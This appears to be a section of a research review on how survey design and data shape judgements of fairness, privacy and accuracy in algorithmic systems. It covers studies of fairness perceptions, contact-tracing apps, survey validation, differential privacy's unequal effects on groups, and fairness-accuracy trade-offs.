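Other experiments have measured how presentation affects judgements of fairness. Van Berkel, Goncalves and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Information Presentation on Fairness Perceptions of Machine Learning Predictors*, asked people which facts an algorithm should use to predict whether a defendant would reoffend or a borrower would fail to repay. They analysed answers from 75 Americans, after excluding five others who had failed both questions about the instructions. Each person judged facts such as age,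 number of past convictions and loan amount in both scenarios. Some saw the data as a scatterplot and others as a short written summary, and half of each group also saw who had reoffended or failed to repay.

Participants' answers changed with how the data were displayed, even though the data were identical. In the lending scenario without outcomes, the written summary more than halved the odds that people would let the algorithm use age and roughly doubled the odds for the loan amount. Participants also rated how fair it was to use each fact, from 0 to 100, and these ratings closely matched their decisions. The average rating was 77 for facts they accepted and 25 for facts they rejected.

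Whether context appeared to have a strong or weak effect also depended on how the choices were presented. Among people who saw scatterplots without outcomes, the odds of accepting a fact were about 3.3 times as high for reoffending as for lending, compared with only about 1.3 times among those who saw scatterplots with outcomes.

The study was small, with about 20 people for each type of display. The two scenarios used different data, and because the lending records did not include ages, the researchers invented ages based on the borrowers' incomes. As in the survey by Bosri and colleagues, the difference between scenarios therefore reflects more than the domain. To check that people understood the task, Van Berkel and colleagues included obviously irrelevant facts, such as a defendant's height, and most participants rejected these.

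*My Model is Unfair, Do People Even Care?* (2023) describes a similar effect in choices between a fair model and a biased one. The fair model was chosen by 49.8 per cent of participants who read about the models in text and 34.8 per cent of those who saw bar charts. This 15-point gap is larger than the gap between any two settings in the results on accuracy and fairness. People also chose the fair model more often when the other one discriminated against their own gender. Using hair colour doesn't rule out such self-interest, since brunettes might tolerate a bias in their favour, and Bosri and colleagues did not ask participants about their hair.

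### Differences between the people surveyed

People who build AI systems may have different priorities from those who live with the results. *How Different Groups Prioritize Ethical Values for Responsible AI* compared survey responses from three groups in the United States: a sample that matched the census on several characteristics, crowd workers who do small paid tasks online, and AI practitioners. After the researchers removed people who had failed attention checks, the groups had 516, 607 and 140 participants, respectively.

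The participants first chose the five values they considered most important from a list of 12. In the census-matched sample, 76 per cent included safety, and more than 60 per cent included performance, privacy and accountability. Practitioners chose fairness, dignity and inclusiveness more often than this sample did, and safety and performance less often. They also rated most values as less important. Part of the difference comes from the makeup of the two groups. For example, 52 per cent of practitioners leaned liberal, compared with 26 per cent of the census-matched sample, and the researchers estimate that this explains about 27 per cent of the difference in how the two groups valued fairness. Most of the practitioners had answered an open call on Twitter, so they may not represent their profession.

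The crowd workers' priorities were close to the public's, which is mildly reassuring for studies that recruit online, including the one by Bosri and colleagues. However, 67 per cent of their participants had a degree, 12 per cent worked in machine learning, and the age groups stopped at 65.

The earlier survey covered a medical clinic, a bank, a marketing company and a film-streaming service. Most participants put privacy before fairness across these scenarios, which agrees with the newer results for mortgages and insurance. The earlier survey didn't include hiring or prison sentencing, the settings where majorities favored fairness in the newer results.

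The two surveys produced different results on fairness and accuracy in lending. Participants in the earlier survey leaned towards fairness for the bank, while 75 per cent of participants in the newer one preferred accuracy for mortgages. The wording is a likely reason. In the earlier survey, a fair system "treats all people equally" and might make predictions "less accurate". In the newer one, the fairest system stops favouring brunettes and gives "highly incorrect" interest rates. The earlier researchers also let people say they were undecided and varied which value came first in the question. An assessment framework based on the newer survey would therefore give fairness less weight in lending than one based on the earlier survey.

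In the older survey, participants put performance ahead of fairness for the clinic and the streaming service, and fairness ahead of performance for the bank and the marketing company. But the scenario, the sample and the participants' backgrounds together accounted for only 3 to 8 per cent of the variation in answers to the trade-off questions. Two people considering the same bank could easily differ more than the average answers for a bank and a clinic. A framework that uses one set of weights for all banks would therefore conflict with the views of many of the people affected, even if those weights matched the average answer exactly.

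Personal experience predicted these differences poorly. People who reported discrimination were more likely to put fairness before privacy, but no more likely to put it before performance. *From Values to Frameworks* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, points out that the survey recorded which values participants chose but not how they reasoned. The written explanations that Bosri and colleagues collected are useful here because they show that people who gave the same answer sometimes meant different things.

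### Weighing several values at once

Asking about two values at a time can exaggerate conflicts, because real systems differ in many ways at once. A conjoint study instead shows people descriptions of whole systems that vary in several features. Researchers combine the features at random and then estimate how much each one changes people's choices or ratings.

*AI-Ethics by Design* (Kieslich, Keller and Starke, 2021) used this method with 1,099 people in Germany. They read descriptions of a tax fraud detection system that varied in explainability, fairness, security, accountability, accuracy, privacy and machine autonomy. On average, people gave the seven principles roughly equal weight, though this could hide groups with opposite priorities. The result contrasts with the large majorities in the American survey, but the country, application and method all differed. Because the study covered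 only one application, it can't show whether the weights would change in another.

A newer conjoint study, *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), examines AI hiring from the applicant's point of view. Participants made eight choices, each between two hiring systems, which varied in six features. The AI might decide alone, screen applicants before a human decides, or only make suggestions to a human. The descriptions also stated whether applicants would get an explanation and how often the system made mistakes, such as wrongly rejecting about 10 or 30 per cent of qualified applicants.

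These numbers make the trade-off much clearer than "slightly" or "highly" incorrect. They also help show why people want a human involved. If applicants prefer a human decision even when both systems have the same error rate, they probably value it for something besides fewer mistakes. Researchers could use the same method to vary the setting and the sensitive information separately, which would show whether people protect criminal records less than other information or protect all information less in hiring. People would still be choosing between imaginary systems, and their choices may not predict what they do when they apply for a real job.

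Most of this evidence comes from a few countries and applications. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Starke, Baleis and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 39 studies of how people judge the fairness of algorithms. Of these, 23 were conducted only in the United States, one in South Korea and one in China, while four covered several countries. Eleven dealt with criminal justice and seven with decisions about work. The studies also defined and measured fairness in different ways, so if results on courts and hiring differ, the cause may be the questions asked rather than the setting.

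## Contact-tracing apps: survey answers and actual behaviour

Covid-19 contact-tracing apps can be used to check whether people's choices between hypothetical systems predict their behaviour, because researchers surveyed thousands of people about such apps in 2020 and governments then released real ones. The surveys identified some features that people disliked but were a poor guide to how many people would install an app.

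### What the apps revealed

A contact-tracing app uses a phone's Bluetooth signal, or sometimes its location, to record which other users have been nearby. If a user later tests positive for the virus, the app warns those who were near them so that they can isolate and get tested.

In a centralised app, an infected user's phone sends its list of contacts to a health authority's server, which works out whom to warn. The authority can therefore learn who met whom. In a decentralised app, phones exchange random codes. An infected user uploads only the codes their own phone sent out, and every other phone checks whether it received any of them. The authority doesn't learn who met whom, although some information can still leak.

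Central records are more useful to public health officials, who can use them to follow up people at risk and see where an outbreak is growing. But an app also needs many users. *Learning From the Past to Improve the Future*, an article on the adoption of these apps, cites simulations in which about 60 per cent of the population had to take part to stop the epidemic. An app that reveals less may prevent more infections if it attracts many more users. The best design therefore depended partly on how much privacy affected people's willingness to use an app.

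### Stated willingness in three countries

*Apps Against the Spread* (Utz, Becker and colleagues, 2020) is one of the largest surveys on this question. It covered 1,003 people in Germany, 1,003 in the United States and 1,019 in China between June and August 2020. The German and American samples matched each country's adult population on characteristics such as age and education, while the Chinese sample represented only internet users.

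Each participant read descriptions of ten imaginary apps, two for each of five purposes: contact tracing, symptom checks, quarantine enforcement, general information and health certificates. The researchers based the descriptions on contextual integrity and on 43 real apps, and varied features such as whether the data identified the user, who received the data, how long the recipient kept them and whether the app malfunctioned. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how likely they were to use each app.

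The first two rows of the table show how many participants leaned towards using an app. The other rows show how a feature changed the odds of a higher rating, compared with an app that collects no identifying data or one whose description names no recipient.

| | Germany | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to use a contact-tracing app | 37% | 32% | 80% |
| Likely to use a quarantine app | 27% | 25% | 72% |
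| App collects data that identify the user | −26% | −15% | +11% |
| Police receive the data | −27% | −23% | no clear effect |
| Private companies receive the data | −25% | −16% | −16% |
| Health authorities receive the data | no clear effect | no clear effect | no clear effect |

These effects are moderate. If a German participant had a 50 per cent chance of rating an app positively, identifying its users would reduce that chance to about 43 per cent. The differences between countries are much larger, and identification had the opposite effect in China. About 60 per cent of the Chinese participants already used a coronavirus app, and local authorities had introduced mandatory health codes months earlier. Chinese participants may have accepted identification because they were used to it, or because a health certificate is little use unless it identifies its holder. Some may have been reluctant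 to criticise a government policy in a survey.

The results on recipients are relevant to the dispute over centralised apps. Germans and Americans objected to police and companies receiving the data, but naming a health authority made no clear difference. This suggests that people worried mainly about data leaving the health system, as contextual integrity would predict. However, the survey did not ask people to compare centralised and decentralised designs directly. Utz and colleagues mention two small or preliminary American surveys that did, with conflicting results. One found a preference for decentralised storage, while in the other most people preferred a central server that could reveal infection hot spots.

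In Germany and the United States, people were also more willing to use an app for contact tracing than for general information, and this difference was larger than the drop in willingness when an app identified its users. But the published analysis estimates a single effect of identification per country, averaged over all five app purposes, so it can't show whether people cared more about privacy in a quarantine app than in a symptom checker. The effects of purpose and identification are also hard to separate in this survey, because every quarantine app in it identified its users.

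*52 Weeks Later* (Kowalewski, Schnitzler and Becker, 2023) tracked attitudes to contact-tracing apps over the first year and a half of the pandemic. Collecting identity-related data still significantly reduced acceptance, and people became less willing to use the apps and saw them as less useful. According to Ruhr University Bochum's *App-cepted?* (2023), about three in ten Germans and Americans saw nothing negative about the apps by spring 2021, but data protection still strongly affected willingness to use them.

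### Who installed the apps

Utz and colleagues surveyed their German participants from 9 to 11 June 2020, before Germany launched its decentralised Corona-Warn-App on 16 June. *Utilizing Health Behavior Change and Technology Acceptance Models to Predict the Adoption of COVID-19 Contact Tracing Apps* reports 27.5 million downloads by May 2021, equal to about 33 per cent of the population. This looks close to the 37 per cent who said they would probably use a contact-tracing app.

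The match between the survey and download figures may be a coincidence. The survey figure is an average over many imaginary apps, including some that sent data to the police, so it should have underestimated willingness to install an app designed to protect privacy. The download figure covers the whole population, including children, and doesn't show how many people kept using the app. In another survey from spring 2020, summarised by Utz and colleagues, 75 per cent of respondents across five countries were willing to install the single app described to them. Willingness was lower in Germany and the United States, but the overall figure is far above the uptake most countries achieved.

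Adoption also depended on things other than privacy. The share of people using Singapore's centralised app, which required a phone number, rose from 42 per cent in September 2020 to 90 per cent a year later. During that time, Singapore connected the app to its check-in system for public places. Australia's centralised app stayed at 28 per cent, and Austria's decentralised one reached 14 per cent. Someone who installed the Singaporean app to enter a shopping centre did not necessarily care less about privacy than an Austrian who never installed one.

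In *Tracking and promoting the usage of a COVID-19 contact tracing app*, Munzert, Selb and colleagues (2021) combined a survey with records of app use from participants' phones to find out who used the German app. People at higher risk of severe illness were more likely to use it, but people at higher risk of exposure were less likely to. This is a problem for public health because an app can break more chains of infection if people who meet many others use it.

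The researchers also showed some participants, chosen at random, videos that explained and promoted the app. The videos had very little effect on uptake, while even small payments increased it strongly. Many non-users may simply not have got round to installing the app, since a small payment would probably have changed few minds if most of them had firmly rejected it on privacy grounds.

Utz and colleagues found a similar pattern. When asked about the negative aspects of coronavirus apps, 40 per cent of the Germans who answered mentioned privacy, but only 11 per cent of the non-users who explained why they had no such app did so. The American figures were 44 and 14 per cent. Many non-users said that no app was available, which was often true at the time, or that they didn't need one. A value can therefore feature prominently in people's criticism of a system without being their main reason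 for avoiding it.

The tracking study also has weaknesses. *Tracking a tracing app*, an article about the project, reports that a technical failure initially prevented the researchers from recording app use on iPhones. It also explains that they needed tracking because the German app protected privacy so well that download statistics gave no information about who used it. Privacy therefore conflicted with evaluating the app as well as with the work of health officials.

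### Privacy messages in Louisiana

Before Ireland released its app in July 2020, researchers tested versions of it in an experiment. *Behavioural pre-testing of COVID Tracker, Ireland's contact-tracing app* reports that extra privacy assurances reduced participants' concerns and increased their engagement. This finding influenced the app's final design. A larger experiment in Louisiana suggests that such assurances don't always help.

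For *Field Evidence of the Effects of Privacy, Data Transparency, and Pro-social Appeals* (2022), Dooley, Turjeman and colleagues worked with the state of Louisiana to advertise its app, CovidDefense, through Google in February 2021. They wrote 14 versions of the advertisement. Half began with a benefit to the public ("Reduce COVID infections") and half with a benefit to the user ("Get notified of COVID exposure"). Most versions added one of three statements about privacy, and some of those versions also said that the app uses information about who the user has been near.

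Google displayed the advertisements about 7 million times, and people clicked on them 28,026 times. People clicked about a third more often on advertisements that cited the public benefit (0.458 per cent of displays) than on those that cited the personal benefit (0.341 per cent).

The effect of privacy statements depended on which benefit came before them. After the public benefit, all three statements raised the odds of a click by 11 to 20 per cent. After the personal benefit, the statement "App data stays on your device" lowered the odds by 38 per cent, and the other two had no clear overall effect. Mentioning the data that the app used slightly reduced clicks after the public benefit and slightly increased them after the personal one. Men's responses accounted for most of these differences.

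So the same promise about the same app could attract people or put them off, perhaps because those who were thinking about their own safety had not considered privacy until the advertisement mentioned it. But the experiment measured only clicks, not installations, and some people may have clicked because they were suspicious and wanted to know more.

The groups that saw the two benefits also differed. Where Google had estimated the viewer's gender, women accounted for 55 per cent of displays of the public benefit and 46 per cent of the personal one. Women clicked more often in general, which would favour the public benefit. The difference in click rates between the two benefits remained when Dooley and colleagues controlled for age and gender, but the viewers may have differed in other ways that Google didn't report.

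The field evidence therefore supports the survey findings that privacy affects interest in an app and that the purpose matters. But it doesn't support the conclusion that more reassurance about privacy always leads to more users.

### Comparing hypothetical choices with real ones

Contact-tracing apps are an imperfect test because the surveys described different apps from those people later saw. Swiss citizenship votes allow a closer comparison. Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on whether to grant citizenship to individual immigrants. Voters cast secret ballots after receiving a leaflet with a short description of each applicant. Researchers can therefore give survey respondents the same official information that the voters had.

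Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015), in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, did this with 1,979 Swiss citizens from the same municipalities. They varied seven characteristics of imaginary applicants, including country of origin, education and language skills, and randomly assigned each participant to one of five designs:

- a short text about one applicant, which was the format most like the leaflets
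- short texts about two applicants
- a table describing one applicant
- a table describing two applicants side by side
- the same table of two applicants, but with a requirement to choose one of them

In the first four designs, participants could accept or reject each applicant separately. The fourth design, the paired conjoint, came closest to the real votes. Its estimates of each characteristic's effect were, on average, within 2 percentage points of the real effects. That error is small compared with the effect of country of origin, since applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia were 15 to 19 points more likely to be rejected than similar Dutch applicants. It is large compared with the effect of a high level of education, which was about 3 points.

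The result is impressive because the survey took place more than ten years after the last referendum, and because respondents might have hidden their prejudice. But voting is unusually similar to answering a survey. In both, a person reads a short description and ticks a box, with little effort or direct cost. Installing an app or hiring someone involves more effort or cost.

A later study of hiring, *Factorial Survey Experiments to Predict Real-World Behavior* (Forster and Neugebauer, 2024), reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers sent 3,002 invented applications to German employers that had advertised apprenticeships. Eight weeks later, they asked the same employers to judge very similar applicants in a survey, and 480 completed it. In practice, employers were 7 percentage points less likely to invite applicants with Turkish names than those with German names, but in the survey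 the difference was almost exactly zero.

Employers might hide discrimination because it is illegal, but the survey also failed on a less sensitive characteristic, dropping out of university. Applicants who had dropped out did 5 points worse than other school leavers in the survey but slightly better in reality, though the real difference could be due to chance. Restricting the analysis to employers who seemed honest or careful did not help. The overall invitation rates were fairly close, at 54 per cent in reality and 59 per cent in the survey, so a survey can roughly predict the overall rate and still be wrong about what influences employers' decisions.

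Forster and Neugebauer's study does not overturn the Swiss result, because it did not test the paired table that had worked best in Switzerland. Employers in their study saw one applicant at a time, then an overview of all eight. Together, the two studies suggest that a survey's accuracy depends on the decision it asks about as well as on its design.

In the study closest to the privacy question, *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment*, Kmetty and Stefkovics (2025) used a Hungarian survey that asked people to rate from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to give researchers their social media data. Nine months later, the researchers made a real request. Of the 769 original participants who were eligible, 62 per cent agreed and 21 per cent completed the donation. Only 35 per cent of those who had given the highest score completed it, compared with 8 per cent of those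 who had given the lowest.

Concern about companies collecting personal data reduced both people's stated willingness to donate data and their actual donations, but the estimated effect on donations was about half as large. Education had no clear effect on stated willingness, yet fewer than 10 per cent of the least educated donated, compared with more than 30 per cent of university graduates. Participants had to download files from several websites and then upload them, so the difficulty of the task probably explains part of the gap. The weaker effect of privacy concern on donations doesn't prove that people exaggerated their concern.

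### Forecasting behaviour and learning what people think is right

A health ministry may survey people about their values to forecast how many will install an app, or to learn which uses of their data they consider acceptable. A gap between answers and behaviour damages the forecast much more than the findings on acceptability.

The German employers' answers, for example, did not correctly predict whom they would invite. But the employers may sincerely believe that a Turkish name should make no difference, and fail to act on this belief when they sort through real applications. The survey would then have measured their moral view correctly. Forster and Neugebauer recommend using such surveys to study judgements and attitudes, which is what researchers originally developed them for.

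Behaviour is also an imperfect measure of values. Some people install an app because they need it to enter a building, and others don't because they are busy or their phone is too old. A developer who concluded from high download figures that users don't mind being identified would be treating a lack of alternatives as consent.

The gap between survey answers and behaviour can still be a warning sign for the second purpose. Employers who think discrimination is justified may hide that view because discrimination is illegal, in which case the survey captures neither their behaviour nor their real opinion. People can also easily endorse privacy when they don't have to give anything up for it. Researchers can encourage more honest answers by guaranteeing anonymity and stating what people would give up under each option.

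Utz and colleagues drew on contextual integrity, but asked participants how likely they were to use each app. Someone who rarely goes out may find a contact-tracing app acceptable but have no use for it, while someone who objects to a health certificate may still expect to need one for travel. A survey meant to set the weights in an assessment framework should therefore ask whether it is acceptable for a particular recipient to get the data under particular conditions. If the framework is also meant to predict whether people will use the system, its developers need records of actual use.

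## How data and method change the trade-off between privacy, fairness and accuracy

Computer experiments can test whether two values conflict in a particular system, whereas surveys such as the one by Bosri and colleagues usually present the conflict as a fact. Researchers train models with and without a privacy or fairness method and compare the results for different groups. Depending on the data and the method, protecting one value has greatly reduced the other, barely affected it or even improved it.

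### Why the same noise affects small groups more

The strength of differential privacy depends on a number called epsilon. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e* to the power of epsilon. When epsilon is 0.1 this factor is about 1.1, so the result reveals very little about whether a given person is in the data. When epsilon is 5 the factor is almost 150, which is a much weaker guarantee.

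*From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI* (Watson, 2026) describes the Laplace mechanism, the standard way to publish a count. The publisher adds a random number that is usually close to zero but occasionally large. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the standard deviation of the noise is √2 divided by epsilon, or about 14 people when epsilon is 0.1.

Suppose a city publishes the sizes of two ethnic groups, one with 9,000 members and one with 100. It adds the same level of noise to both counts, producing a typical error of 14 people, which is 0.16 per cent of the larger group but 14 per cent of the smaller one. To reduce the smaller group's error to 1 per cent, the city would have to raise epsilon to about 1.4, which would weaken everyone's privacy.

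Small groups also have more sampling error, but the error from privacy noise grows faster as a group shrinks. If half the people in a sample of 9,000 qualify for a benefit, the sampling error is about 0.5 percentage points and the noise error is about 0.16 points. In a sample of 100, the sampling error is 5 points and the noise error is 14. Slides on *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, from the American standards agency NIST, warn that this effect can create or amplify systemic bias.

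### How private training works

Models that learn from data need a different technique. The most common one is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. In ordinary training, the computer takes a random batch of examples and calculates a gradient for each, which is a list of numbers showing how to adjust the model to reduce its error on that example. It averages the gradients, adjusts the model slightly and moves on to another batch. DP-SGD adds two operations, clipping and noise:

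1. Calculate a separate gradient for each example in the batch.
2. Clip the gradients, which means shrinking any that are longer than a set limit. This caps the influence of each example.
3. Add the clipped gradients together, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and divide by the size of the batch.
4. Update the model using the result, then repeat with a new batch.

Every round uses up some privacy, so the developer keeps a running total to work out epsilon for the whole training.

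Rare groups can lose the most accuracy for two reasons. First, a model tends to learn common patterns first, so its errors on rare cases stay large and produce long gradients, which clipping shortens the most. If the limit is 1, clipping removes two thirds of a gradient of length 3 but eleven twelfths of a gradient of length 12. Second, each batch contains few rare examples, so their combined effect on the model may be small compared with the noise.

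### The first demonstration

In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) were the first to show this effect in DP-SGD. They used MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digit images, and cut the training images of the digit 8 from 5,851 to 500. They kept about 6,000 images of every other digit, so a batch of 256 contained only two or three 8s.

With ordinary training, the model recognised 97 per cent of the 8s and 99 per cent of the 2s. With private training at an epsilon of about 6, it recognised 98 per cent of the 2s but only 77 per cent of the 8s. With either clipping or noise alone, it recognised 93 per cent of the 8s, so most of the drop in accuracy came from combining them. Longer training did not close the gap. Larger batches narrowed it but weakened privacy.

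The researchers found the same pattern in more realistic tasks. They trained a model to classify gender from 29,500 photographs of lighter-skinned people and 500 of darker-skinned people, and private training reduced accuracy more for the darker-skinned group. They also trained a model to judge the sentiment of 60,000 tweets in Standard American English and 1,000 in African-American English, and private training reduced accuracy more for the tweets in African-American English.

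These two tests are harder to interpret than the one with digits. The photographs of darker-skinned people came from a different collection, so the groups differed in more than skin colour and size. To make the tweets easier to learn, the researchers added a special emoji to about 90 per cent of them, which revealed both the sentiment and the group. The tests show that the effect also occurs with data other than digits, but they are a poor guide to its size in a real application.

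Even in these experiments, rarity was not the only cause of lost accuracy. In a test with photographs of plants and animals, the model classified reptiles well with or without privacy, although they were relatively rare. *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020) reports that in one test, accuracy fell by 7 points for well-represented classes and 68 points for an underrepresented one. But on two other datasets, Adult and Dutch, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority.

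### Contrary results from medical images

Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues (2023), in *Private, fair and accurate*, tested private training on 193,311 chest X-rays of 45,016 patients at a German hospital. They trained a model to detect eight findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the right lung. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the model scores a random image with a given finding higher than a random one without it. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50 per cent.

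The average AUROC was 89.7 per cent with ordinary training, 87.4 per cent with private training at an epsilon of 7.89, and 83.1 per cent at the very strict epsilon of 0.29. The drop in AUROC for each finding was almost unrelated to how many examples of it the data contained (correlation 0.06). Findings that were already hard to detect tended to have the largest drops.

Patients under 30 were the smallest age group, but the model was most accurate for them, and their advantage grew as privacy became stricter. The researchers think this is because younger patients cooperate better during the X-ray and have simpler images. This fits the earlier work by Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov, who also found that the groups with the lowest accuracy before private training lost the most. The 8s in their study were difficult for the model because they were rare, but the young patients were easy despite being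 rare.

The researchers had also pretrained the hospital model on 210,652 public X-rays, so it had less to learn from the protected images. This seemed to help underrepresented groups most. A second test, without pretraining, used only 1,625 CT scans, 867 of them from patients with pancreatic cancer. Private training caused no significant loss of performance at an epsilon of 8, but at about 1 or below, the model began to perform noticeably worse for older patients.

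Some details limit what other hospitals can conclude. The researchers compared patients by age and sex, but not by ethnicity. They calculated a gap in accuracy but called it "statistical parity difference", which normally means a gap in selection rates. The privacy guarantee for the X-rays protects single images, and patients had more than four each on average, so the protection for a whole patient is weaker than the stated epsilon suggests.

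*A Survey on Trustworthiness in Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2024) reports that researchers who adapted large pre-trained models to two medical imaging benchmarks also found that gaps between groups were no larger with private training than without it.

### Different datasets, measures and methods

Researchers have more recently studied when private training harms fairness. Demelius, Kowald and colleagues (2025), in *Private and Fair Machine Learning*, compared ordinary and private training on six datasets, with epsilon at 5. Private training reduced overall accuracy on all six, but its effect on the gap between groups varied. In the table, "yes" means a statistically significant change.

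| Dataset and task | Groups compared | Wider gap in accuracy | Wider gap in AUROC | Tuning narrowed the accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: income | Men and women | Yes | No | Yes |
| LSAC: bar exam result | Men and women | No | No | Yes |
| Compas: re-arrest | Men and women | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ACSEmployment: employment | People with and without difficulty seeing | No | Yes | No |
| CelebA: gender in photographs | People with and without glasses | Yes | Yes | No |
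| MNIST: handwritten digits | The digits 2 and 8 | Yes | Yes | No |

On the Adult and ACSEmployment data, whether private training appears to reduce fairness depends on how performance is measured. An assessor who looked only at accuracy would conclude that private training had made the income model less fair but not the employment model, while one who used AUROC would conclude that only the employment model had become less fair.

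The last column concerns tuning, the choice of settings such as the batch size and the speed of learning. Developers often reuse settings that worked well for an ordinary model, and a 2023 study suggested this was the main cause of the unfairness. Demelius and colleagues tuned the private models separately, trying up to 384 combinations. This improved overall accuracy on every dataset but narrowed the accuracy gap on only three. Tuning is still worthwhile, though it can leak some private information.

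The amount of accuracy lost to privacy also depends on the type of model. Watson reproduces results by Pannekoek and Spigler, who used the Adult data with epsilon at 0.1. Their neural network lost only about 0.1 points of accuracy when they made it private, while logistic regression, a simpler model, lost 21 points. When they also required the private network to select similar shares of each group, the gap in selection rates fell from 13.6 to 4.8 points and accuracy fell by just one more point.

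In *Does Privacy Always Harm Fairness?*, Nichani, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that privacy's effect on fairness can depend on the data. They add privacy noise to the data before training and ask how easily the best possible model could tell positive from negative cases in each group. In the simplest case, where the data follow bell curves, this "separability" equals *d*² / (8(*s*² + *v*)). Here *d* is the distance between the averages of the positive and negative cases, *s*² is the variance within each, and *v* is the variance of the noise.

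Suppose a lender uses a score to predict who will repay. In group A, people who would repay score 10 points higher on average than people who would not, and the standard deviation is 2. In group B, the difference is 4 points. The table shows what happens when the lender adds noise with a variance of 1, for two possible standard deviations in group B.

| | Separability before noise | Separability after noise |
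|---|---|---|
| Group A | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Group B, standard deviation 1 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Gap between A and B | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| Group B, standard deviation 0.5 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Gap between A and B | 4.9 | 0.9 |

The same noise widens the gap in the first case and closes most of it in the second, but there the gap narrows because the lender's predictions become much worse for group B, which had been better off, and somewhat worse for group A. Nichani and colleagues call this kind of improvement "free fairness" when the model is fairer at the same level of accuracy. People in group B might not consider it free, since their predictions become less accurate without becoming more accurate for anyone in group A.

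On real data, the noise barely changed the gap for six numerical features from the Adult dataset, and it narrowed the gap in an MNIST digit task. Demelius and colleagues found wider accuracy gaps on both datasets, but they added noise to gradients instead of data, compared other digits and used a different measure. Even a claim about one dataset, such as "privacy harms fairness on Adult", is therefore incomplete unless it names the method and the measure.

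Two other papers support the view that group size only partly explains unequal harm. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026), a theoretical analysis, traces this harm to differences in the groups' features, the severity of clipping and the number of examples. *Not All Minorities Are Equal* (2026) tested private image generators and found that a group's share of the data did not fully explain how much image quality it lost.

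All these experiments define privacy as protection for training data. The trade-off changes if privacy instead means asking applicants for as little information as possible. *Fair Inputs and Fair Outputs* (Rastegarpanah, Crovella and Gummadi, 2020) considers a lender that can decide on some applicants from their credit score and job alone, but needs to know the education of others. If it asks everyone about education, it collects unnecessary information from some applicants. If it asks nobody, its decisions are less accurate for those whose education matters. If it asks only those applicants, it treats people unequally. The paper presents an algorithm that checks whether a dataset creates this conflict, and reports that the conflict was common in real data.

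### Fairness and accuracy in public programmes

Researchers long assumed that making a model fairer must make it less accurate, because a fairness rule excludes some of the models a developer could otherwise choose. Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, measured the cost in four settings where an organisation can help only a limited number of cases:

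- mental health outreach to 500 people at risk of being jailed in Johnson County, Kansas
- safety inspections of apartment buildings in San Jose, California
- support for 10,000 students at risk of dropping out of school in El Salvador
- help for 1,000 teachers' funding requests on the crowdfunding site DonorsChoose

The first three were projects with government agencies, and the researchers devised the fourth from public data. They defined fairness as equal recall, meaning that the programme reaches the same share of people in need in each group. They measured accuracy as precision, the share of selected cases that were in need. Before correction, the gaps in recall ranged from 50 per cent in Kansas to as much as 250 per cent in El Salvador.

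To correct them, the researchers set a separate cut-off score for each group, keeping the total number of selected cases the same. They chose the cut-offs using past data and tested them on later data. The correction greatly improved fairness and changed precision by no more than 1 percentage point in any setting. None of the changes in precision was statistically significant. That alone would not prove that the correction has no effect on precision, but changes this small are small enough to ignore in most programmes.

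The loss of precision is probably small because people just above and just below a cut-off have similar risks. Suppose the Kansas programme replaced 40 people who each had a 30 per cent chance of being jailed with 40 who each had a 28 per cent chance. On average, it would make 0.8 fewer correct choices out of 500, lowering precision by 0.16 percentage points.

The result may not hold for every use. Larger changes could be needed if a bank approves most applicants, or if a rule requires equal selection rates for groups whose needs differ. The method also requires the organisation to know each person's group, which an American car lender is generally not allowed to record.

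The labels matter too. In Kansas, the model's prediction counted as correct if the person was later booked into jail. Bookings, like the arrests in the COMPAS data, are an imperfect record of crime, but they are arguably the right outcome to predict for a programme that aims to keep people out of jail.

### When the recorded labels are wrong

Accuracy usually means agreement with recorded labels, such as past hiring decisions. If those decisions were biased, a model can score well by repeating the bias. In an invented example, an employer has records on 100 applicants from each of two groups, and its managers rated 50 people in group A and 30 in group B as qualified. Model 1 selects exactly those people, while Model 2 selects the same people and 20 more from group B.

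| | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People selected from A and B | 50 and 30 | 50 and 50 |
| Accuracy according to the records | 100% | 90% |
| True accuracy if the records are right | 100% | 90% |
| True accuracy if the managers wrongly rejected those 20 people | 90% | 100% |

Measured against the records, fairness lowers accuracy by 10 points, but if the managers were biased, it raises real accuracy by 10 points. The employer can't tell from the records alone whether the managers were biased, so it needs other evidence, such as how well similar people performed after another firm hired them.

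Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, tested this idea with simulated data, so they knew the correct labels. They corrupted some of these labels to disadvantage one group, trained several models on the corrupted labels, and measured fairness by comparing selection rates between groups. The fairer models were often less accurate when judged against corrupted labels, but more accurate when judged against the correct ones. This advantage grew with the number of corrupted labels.

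The result depends on an assumption that the researchers call "we're all equal", which here means that the share of truly qualified people is the same in each group. They built this assumption into their simulated data. They also tested real records from the COMPAS dispute, treating the recorded reoffending as the truth. When they removed some cases so that the groups had equal reoffending rates, fairness and accuracy again rose together. When they left the rates unequal, fairness reduced accuracy until they had corrupted enough labels, after which it increased accuracy.

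This matches a mathematical result by Menon and Williamson, which *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) summarises. A model can achieve both maximum accuracy and equal selection rates only if the true outcome is statistically independent of the group. People who disagree about whether fairness reduces accuracy therefore often disagree about each group's true outcome rate, and testing a model on biased records can't resolve that disagreement.

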